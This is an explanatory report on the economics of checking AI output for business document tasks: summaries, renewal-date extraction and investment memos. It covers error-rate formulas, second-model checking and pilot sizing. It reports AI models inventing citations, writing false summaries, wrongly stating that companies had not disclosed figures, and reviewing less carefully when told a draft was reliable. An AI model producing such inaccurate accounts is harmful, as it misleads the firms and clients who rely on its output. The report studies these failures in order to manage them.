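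Another of the Bureau's English cases shows that supplying a source text does not prevent embellishment if the prompt invites it. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case and asked it to write a victim personal statement, which courts can consider when sentencing. The prompt asked for the "most tear-jerking" version possible and for the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal dismissed the offender's challenge to a four-year sentence, but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The officer was taken off frontline duties.

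The prompt for that task asked for emotional effect instead of an accurate account. Following it could have led a model to go beyond what the mother had said, even though the task looked grounded because her own words were in the transcript. A firm could make a milder version of the same mistake by asking for a "compelling" summary of a customer's complaint.

### Why incidents can't be turned into a failure rate

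Invented citations greatly outnumber false summaries in these records. This doesn't mean that open-ended writing fails more often, because a failure has to pass through several stages before anyone can count it:

recorded incidents = uses × share with an error × share of errors noticed × share of those made public

Charlotin's 2,334 cases can't be converted into an error rate, because the number of court filings prepared with AI is unknown. If people had used AI for one million filings, the cases would be 0.23% of them. If they had used it for 20 million, the figure would be 0.012%. Both figures would be too low as error rates, since they leave out errors that nobody noticed or that never led to a decision. Hicks cites a survey of law students working at firms over the summer, in which 96% said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people are using AI and the number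 of cases is falling, the rate per filing may be falling faster than the count.

The bigger problem for comparing tasks is that people notice some errors far more often than others. An invented citation is easy to prove, because a search of a legal database will usually show whether the case exists. The opposing lawyer has good reason to check, and the judge's decision is often public. An omission from an internal summary is harder to catch, because someone has to read the original and judge whether the missing information matters, and no opposing lawyer is checking. Anyone at the firm who does find it will probably correct it and tell nobody outside.

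Suppose a large firm produces 100,000 internal summaries and 1,000 legal briefs in a year:

| | Internal summaries | Legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share with a serious error | 5% | 2% |
| Documents with a serious error | 5,000 | 20 |
| Share of those that become public | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Public incidents | 5 | 10 |

In this invented example, the briefs cause twice as many public incidents, although the summaries have a higher error rate and 250 times as many serious errors. Anyone relying on news reports alone would conclude that the firm should worry more about its briefs. Real figures could show either task to be more dependable.

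The false summaries that did become public fit this explanation. The BBC saw its name above a story it hadn't published, and another summary called the German publisher a scammer. Both could easily see the summary and had a strong reason to complain. If an AI summary of last week's sales meetings leaves out a customer's warning, the manager who receives it can't rely on the customer to complain, because the customer will never see it.

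Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. That may be right, given how widely lawyers now use AI, but no one can confirm it from the list without a count of the filings that were never challenged.

An audit can give a better record of failures than complaints do because it starts with the documents. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers to see whether the cited works existed. They conservatively estimate that researchers published 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals' checks caught only a fraction of such errors.

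Dividing 146,932 by 111 million gives 0.13%, but the share for 2025 must be higher because the audit also covers papers from other years. This share measures how many invented references reach readers after authors have removed some. It differs from the rate at which language models invent references, because people wrote many of the papers without one.

A similar audit of summaries would be much harder. Software can check 111 million references because each one can be matched against real publications, but there is no comparable lookup for omissions. Most of the summaries that businesses produce also stay inside the company.

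## Choosing what to deploy and how much to check

Firms have to decide which tasks to give a model before there is a reliable public record of failures. To decide, a firm can estimate how much an error would cost, how long a check takes and how many errors the check would catch, and then compare the total cost of each way of working.

### The economics of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that a task is safe to automate only if it passes two tests. The model must do it for less than a person would charge, and a person must be able to verify the result for less than the firm is willing to spend on verification. That divides work into four zones (the names are theirs, the examples are not):

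| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: a contract date with its source beside it | Runaway Risk Zone: a summary of a huge file in which any omission could matter |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a boiler | Pure Tacit Zone: choosing a chief executive |

Firms still have a reason to automate work in the Runaway Risk Zone, because they get the savings immediately, while the losses come later and often fall on others.

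In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

wage of the person checking × time until the truth comes out ÷ that person's experience

The time needed to discover a mistake can range from milliseconds, for an error caught by a compiler, to years, for a bad investment. Experienced people check faster, but their checking costs more if their pay rises faster than their speed.

Counting the wait as a cost makes sense for an investor, who carries the risk the whole time, but it fits document work less well. An exit fee missing from a summary might not come to light for three years, but a lawyer with the contract could find it in an hour, and a firm deciding whether to check needs to know how long the check would take. The paper is also theoretical and doesn't measure what verification costs in any real task. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that if checking is hard only because nobody has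 invested in tools for it, it should get easier as the tools improve.

The economist Daron Acemoglu distinguishes tasks that are easy for AI to learn from hard ones, where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He argues that even this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from easy tasks.

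Those two features don't always go together. A proof of a famous conjecture is extremely hard to find, but Lean can check it objectively. A summary seems easy to write, but what it should include depends on the reader. Which tasks are easy also changes over time. Catalini and colleagues expect a task to become automatable once someone finds a reliable way to measure its results, and scores on freelance projects have already risen steeply.

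### Comparing three ways of working

Suppose a firm has many similar items to process, such as contracts or memos. It can use the model's output unchecked, have a person check it, or have a person do the work without the model. The average cost per item is then

unchecked = *pL*

checked = *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *pdr*

manual = *h* + *qL*

Here *p* is the share of items the model gets wrong, and *L* is the average loss when someone relies on a wrong one. Checking an item costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors, and each caught error costs *r* to repair. Doing an item by hand costs *h*, and people get a share *q* of items wrong. That share is rarely zero, as the lawyers' errors in Vals AI's first study show. The formulas ignore the price of running the model, which is usually small, and the time checkers spend on false alarms.

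Checking is cheaper than not checking when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*d*(*L* − *r*))

In reality *c* and *d* depend on each other, because a longer check catches more. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) allows for *c* to rise more and more steeply as a checker moves from spotting obvious errors to recalculating results or consulting an expert. It also assumes that a worker who finds an error redoes the whole task, which would make *r* as large as *h*.

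*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how long a person should spend checking a model's output. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, and each further minute of checking has the same chance of finding it if it hasn't been found yet. Five minutes of checking then catches 63% of errors, ten minutes 86% and fifteen minutes 95%. If a missed error wastes 600 minutes of work and repairing a caught one takes ten, checking isn't worth starting when the model is wrong less than about 0.85% of the time (5 ÷ 590).

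Above that rate, the best amount of checking leaves errors in 0.85% of items, however often the model is wrong. The checker should spend about 12 minutes per item if the model is wrong 10% of the time, and about 50 seconds if it is wrong 1% of the time. A better model therefore saves time but doesn't lower the final error rate until it is good enough to use unchecked.

This assumes that the checker knows the error rate. A checker who believes it is 1% when it is really 10% will stop after 50 seconds and let through errors in 8.5% of items. Lijo calculates that stopping early saves about 12 minutes per item, but that the extra errors result in a net loss equivalent to 33.5 minutes per item.

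### Renewal dates with quoted passages

Suppose a firm needs the renewal date of every supplier contract, and the model returns each date with the passage it came from. The figures here are invented. A clerk's time costs £1 a minute. Checking a date against its passage takes 30 seconds, correcting a wrong date takes two minutes, and finding a date without the model takes eight minutes. The model gets 2% of dates wrong, and a clerk working alone gets 1% wrong.

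The loss from a wrong date depends on how the firm uses the date. It might be £10 if the date goes into a rough forecast of next year's workload, £400 if the firm pays for an extra month of software, and £20,000 if the error ties the firm into a large contract for another year.

| Loss from a wrong date | Unchecked | Checked, 90% of errors caught | Checked, 45% caught | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
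| £10 | £0.20 | £0.56 | £0.63 | £8.10 |
| £400 | £8.00 | £1.34 | £4.92 | £12.00 |
| £20,000 | £400.00 | £40.54 | £220.52 | £208.00 |

If the check catches 90% of errors, it is worth doing once a wrong date costs more than about £30. But it could easily catch only half that share. Suppose half of the model's errors occur because an amendment changed the date and the model quoted the original clause. The quoted passage is genuine and the date matches it, so a clerk who compares the two will approve the error. Manual work then becomes the cheapest option once a wrong date costs more than about £7,500.

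For the largest contracts, searching each file for amendments is a better option for the firm than any of these. If a two-minute search raised the share caught from 45% to 90%, it would cost £2 and save £180.

### A research memo with citations

A memo makes far more claims than a single extracted fact such as a renewal date, so it has more chances to contain an error. For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies from the companies' official filings. An automatic program then checked 77,272 claims against those filings. The filings contradicted between 1.2% and 1.8% of each agent's claims, but 37% to 41% of its memos contained at least one contradicted claim. People reviewed 200 of the contradictions the program had flagged and confirmed 188.

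The errors clustered more in some agents' memos than in others. OpenAI's Codex made 63 claims per memo and got 1.77% of them wrong. If its errors had been independent, about 68% of its memos would have contained at least one, but only 37% did. The Codex memos with errors averaged three wrong claims each, compared with about one and a half for the other agents, so an analyst who finds one error in a Codex memo should keep looking for more.

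Suppose a firm wants such memos, with citations, and 40% of them contain an important error. The 40% comes from Luo and colleagues, who didn't judge how serious the errors were, and the other figures are invented. An analyst costs £1 a minute, takes eight hours to write a memo and two hours to check one, and makes an important error in 10% of memos written by hand. Fixing an error costs £20.

| Loss from a wrong memo | Unchecked | Checked, 75% of errors caught | Checked, 50% caught | Manual |
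|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £40 | £136 | £144 | £490 |
| £2,000 (a client meeting) | £800 | £326 | £524 | £680 |
| £20,000 (an investment decision) | £8,000 | £2,126 | £4,124 | £2,480 |

As with the renewal dates, a firm should use the memo unchecked when little is at stake, check it when the stakes are higher, and do the work manually when the stakes are high and the checker misses too many errors. If the checker catches 75% of errors, checking is worth the cost when more than about £420 is at stake. If it catches 50%, manual work becomes cheaper when more than about £3,560 is at stake.

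Two hours is a realistic amount of time to check a memo that takes eight hours to write. Lijo takes figures from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of office work, in which experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. If people review everything, even a perfect model that worked instantly could make this work only 3.7 times faster. OpenAI had announced that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure excludes review time.

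The citations matter because without them the analyst has to find the evidence before judging the claim. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates the cost of using an AI agent to fact-check misinformation articles written by other models. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, but checking it cost over 20 cents. Across all the models tested, web searches accounted for about two thirds of the cost of checking.

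### Why omissions cost more to find

A reader can check a statement against a quoted passage without reading the rest of the source. Checking time therefore grows with the length of the output. At 20 seconds per claim, checking a summary with eight claims takes about three minutes, whether the source has two pages or 200.

A reader has to look through the whole source to be sure the model left nothing out, so this check takes more work the longer the source is. Comparing a summary with a quoted passage can't show that nothing is missing. The earlier summary of the supply contract left out the exit fee, yet it would pass any check against a quotation because everything in it is in the clause.

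A statement that something is absent is just as hard to check, because there is no passage to quote in support of it. In 132 cases, a third of its contradicted claims, Codex wrote in a memo that a company hadn't disclosed a figure when it had. In one memo on Home Depot, it made this error in three sections about the growth in comparable sales, which the company's earnings release gave as 0.8%.

With a schema, an omitted item shows up as a blank field, so the reader knows what to look for and can search the source for words such as "renewal" or "term". But this works only for items the firm thought to ask about, and only if the source uses the expected words.

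### A summary to avoid and a draft to send unread

A grounded task can be a worse candidate for automation than an open-ended one because omissions are hard to find. For example, a manufacturer might want summaries of safety complaint files, which managers will use to decide whether to recall a product. It might also want imaginary customers for its sales staff to practise on.

| | Complaints summary | Practice customer |
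|---|---|---|
| Share the model gets wrong | 5% | 20% |
| Loss from an error | £50,000 | £5 |
| Cost of a check, and share of errors caught | £110, 70% | £3, 90% |
| Cost of repair | £10 | £1 |
| Cost by hand, and share people get wrong | £120, 1% | £30, 5% |
| **Total if unchecked** | £2,500 | £1.00 |
| **Total if checked** | £860 | £3.28 |
| **Total if manual** | £620 | £30.25 |

The firm should write the complaints summary by hand. Checking it properly costs almost as much as writing it, because the checker must read the whole file, and a fluent draft makes omissions harder to notice. A quick look that cost £10 and caught 10% of errors would bring the total cost to £2,260, barely less than with no check. The firm can use the practice customers without reading them first, even though a fifth are useless, because a bad one wastes only a few minutes of a trainee's time.

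The result for the summary depends heavily on how often people miss something important. If they did so in more than about 1.5% of files, the checked summary would be cheaper. Few firms know their own staff's miss rate, so they should measure it before ruling out the model.

### Quoted passages and blank fields

Software can check with little effort whether a quotation appears in the source. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) did this for 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals, and 90.12% matched the source text word for word. Many of the rest were probably genuine, because the model had taken them from a part of the record that the software didn't search.

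Looser matching gives similar results. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), between 6% and 8% of the passages Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied as evidence had no close match in the papers. The share fell to between 0.6% and 1.4% when passages describing tables and figures were excluded. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a study of extracting statements from criminal court opinions, reports that checking the extracted text against the source effectively eliminated invented wording.

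Matching a quotation to the source proves only that the words appear there. A model could quote the renewal clause from the wrong contract in a bundle, or take the wrong date from the right clause. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) found that fixed rules could check references to laws and principles, but that checking free-text fields would need a second model, which might also hallucinate. Quotations therefore make checking much less work, but a person still has to do it.

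A model that is allowed to abstain may misjudge when to do so. *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature* compared older tools with human reviewers on 363 questions about research papers. The reviewers found no relevant information for 26% of the questions. Elicit answered all but one question, so it missed almost nothing but also answered nearly all the questions that should have been left blank. GPT-4 Turbo abstained more often, but it still answered more than half of the questions that should have been left blank, and it left blank more than a quarter of those that had an answer.

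Leaving a field blank is most valuable when errors are hard to catch. In the renewal-date example with a £400 loss, a blank sends the contract to a clerk at a total cost of £12. If the model is only 80% sure of a date and the clerk's check catches 90% of errors, a guess costs £8.86 on average, so the firm should prefer the guess. If the check catches only 45% of errors, the average cost of a guess rises to £44.68 and the blank is better.

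### A second model as checker

Running a second model as a check is cheap, and some results are encouraging. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted the same data. Accuracy was 94% when the two agreed, compared with about 80% for a single model, and hallucinations fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) also found that having several models check each other worked well on papers about a muscle protein. Comparing the models' answers with the human-compiled dataset revealed several errors in the latter.

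Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct on hard items. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, reanalysed the four models' answers from the earlier test on neuroimaging papers. All four gave the same answer for 910 of 1,994 items. Of those answers, 14.2% failed to match the experts' wording, and 4.7% were wrong in meaning.

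| Difficulty of the item | Unanimous answers | Share that matched the experts exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 524 | 96.6% |
| Medium | 365 | 73.2% |
| High | 21 | 38.1% |

Each of the four models was wrong in meaning on about 18% of items. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong together on about 0.1% of items (0.18⁴), but they gave the same wrong answer on 43 items, or 2.2%. Some items are harder for every model, and a second model's opinion adds least on these, even though they are the items a firm most needs to check.

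Models also tend to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The share was higher for more accurate models and slightly higher for models from the same company. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 hard science questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. A firm adding a second model should choose one from another developer, but shouldn't expect its errors to be independent of the first model's.

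A model that reviews a draft may also check less carefully if it is told that the writer rarely makes mistakes. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts had a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer caught every error. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up seven fewer figures on average, and 22.5% of the briefs still had an error after review. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. Firms should therefore be careful about describing the writing model as reliable in the reviewer's instructions.

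Open-ended arguments are even harder to review. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) asked leading models about a flawed proof in a 1985 economics paper. Every model first called the proof correct, and the error emerged only after the researcher, who already knew where it was, steered the conversation towards it.

### Reviewing only the doubtful items

Many systems send only low-confidence items to a person for checking. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested how much work this saves, using four models on six types of financial services document tasks. The aim was to keep errors to at most 1% of items in the final output.

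| Setup | Share a person must review | Kept errors within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100% | 20 of 20 cases |
| Cites sources, states confidence, may decline | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| The same, then checks its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 |

With a plain request, the reviewer cannot tell which items are doubtful and must check them all. Asking the model to check its own work nearly doubled the running time without detectably improving accuracy. Ahuja concludes that only the self-checking setup exceeded the error limit, but it did so in just one more case than the setup without the self-check, so the two are hard to tell apart.

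Confidence was useful for some tasks, but for summaries of real filings it was barely better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones. The summaries were scored only on whether their quotations appeared in the filing, so omissions didn't count. Every model extracted fixed fields with 100% accuracy, but the documents were artificial and cleaner than real contracts.

Some published estimates of how much human checking can be skipped rely on hindsight. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of about 7,000 field checks by a model needed no human intervention. People established this by looking at the results, so a reviewer with a new application wouldn't know which 76% to skip. Ahuja's figure for the setup with citations and confidence would have been 40% instead of 49% if the cut-off had been chosen after seeing the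 errors.

Sanlier and colleagues estimate that reviewers' work would fall by 59% if they accepted the answers all four models agreed on and quickly checked those only three agreed on. This assumes that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full one, although more than a quarter of the answers three models agreed on were wrong in meaning. Most of the saving doesn't depend on that assumption, because it comes from the 46% of items with unanimous answers, which nobody would check.

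Skipping items makes little sense when checks are cheap. In the renewal-date example, reviewing half the contracts instead of all of them would save about 25p per contract. If 1% of dates were still wrong afterwards, at a loss of £400 each, the errors would cost an average of £4 per contract. Checking every date and catching 90% of the errors brings the total cost to £1.34 per contract. Confidence scores are more useful where each check takes an hour, provided the firm has confirmed that low scores pick out the errors.

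### How large a pilot should be

One successful demonstration is weak evidence that a model is dependable. In Ahuja's tests, 57 of 72 combinations of task, model and setup got everything right on one try with one case, but only 32 met a stricter standard that covered accuracy, consistency, genuine quotations and useful confidence scores.

A firm can use a pilot to estimate an upper limit on a model's error rate. If the model gets a share *p* of items wrong, the chance that *n* random items contain no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, that chance is about 5%, so a firm that finds no errors in 300 random items can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For any sample with no errors, the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of items, which gives about 3% for 100 items.

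A pilot that finds a few errors is still useful, but the upper limit on the error rate is higher. With one error in 300 items, the limit is about 1.6%, and with three it is about 2.6%.

The number of items needed depends on what the firm hopes to prove. For the renewal dates, with 90% of errors caught, using the model unchecked is the cheapest option only if its error rate is below these limits:

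| Loss from a wrong date | Error rate below which checking doesn't pay | Clean items needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 6.9% | About 43 |
| £400 | 0.14% | About 2,150 |
| £20,000 | 0.003% | About 108,000 |

It isn't worth auditing 108,000 contracts by hand to avoid a 30-second check of each item. When errors are this expensive and checks this quick, the firm should check every item and use the pilot to measure how well the checking works.

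The sample has to be drawn at random from real work, including bad scans and odd formats. The items also need to be reasonably independent. Three hundred fields from 15 contracts provide much less evidence than 300 fields from 300 contracts, because one badly scanned contract could spoil 20 fields at once. An error rate limit of 1% per field still allows errors in about 18% of records with 20 fields each, if the errors are independent.

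Whoever marks the pilot should work from the full contract, without seeing the model's answer first. Checking the answers only against the passages they quote would miss omissions, so the firm's 95% confidence would apply to an error rate that excludes them. At eight minutes each, 300 contracts take 40 hours. If a second person also extracts the dates by hand, the firm can estimate its human error rate.

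To estimate the share of errors that checkers catch, the firm can plant known mistakes in some of the output and count how many the checkers correct. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the estimate is probably too high. The planted errors should include missing items and superseded clauses as well as wrong digits.

### When to test again

A firm should repeat the pilot whenever something that affects the error rate changes, such as the model version, the prompt or schema, the software for reading scans, or the type of document. The log of model versions that FINRA suggests will show when the model has changed. Vals AI describes its own legal study as a snapshot that needs repeating to stay relevant.

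A change in how people use the output matters just as much, even if the model stays the same. If renewal dates collected for a rough forecast start to trigger automatic cancellations, the loss from a wrong date could rise from £10 to thousands of pounds. The dates would then need checking, even though it was right to skip the checks before.

Keeping the pilot documents and their correct answers makes the next test much less work, since the firm can run a new version on the same documents and check only the results that changed. But if staff adjust the prompt until it does well on those documents, the score will overstate how well it does on others, so they should add new documents to the test.

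Checking small samples regularly can reveal unannounced changes. Suppose a firm fully checks 50 random items a week and investigates whenever it finds two or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, it will have a false alarm in about 9% of weeks. If the rate jumps to 5%, the firm has a 72% chance of noticing in the first week and a 92% chance within two. Catalini and colleagues expect more checking to take this form, because the volume of AI output can grow much faster than the number of people able to check it. Sampling won't stop an individual error from reaching a customer, though, so it suits tasks where errors do serious harm only when there are many of them.
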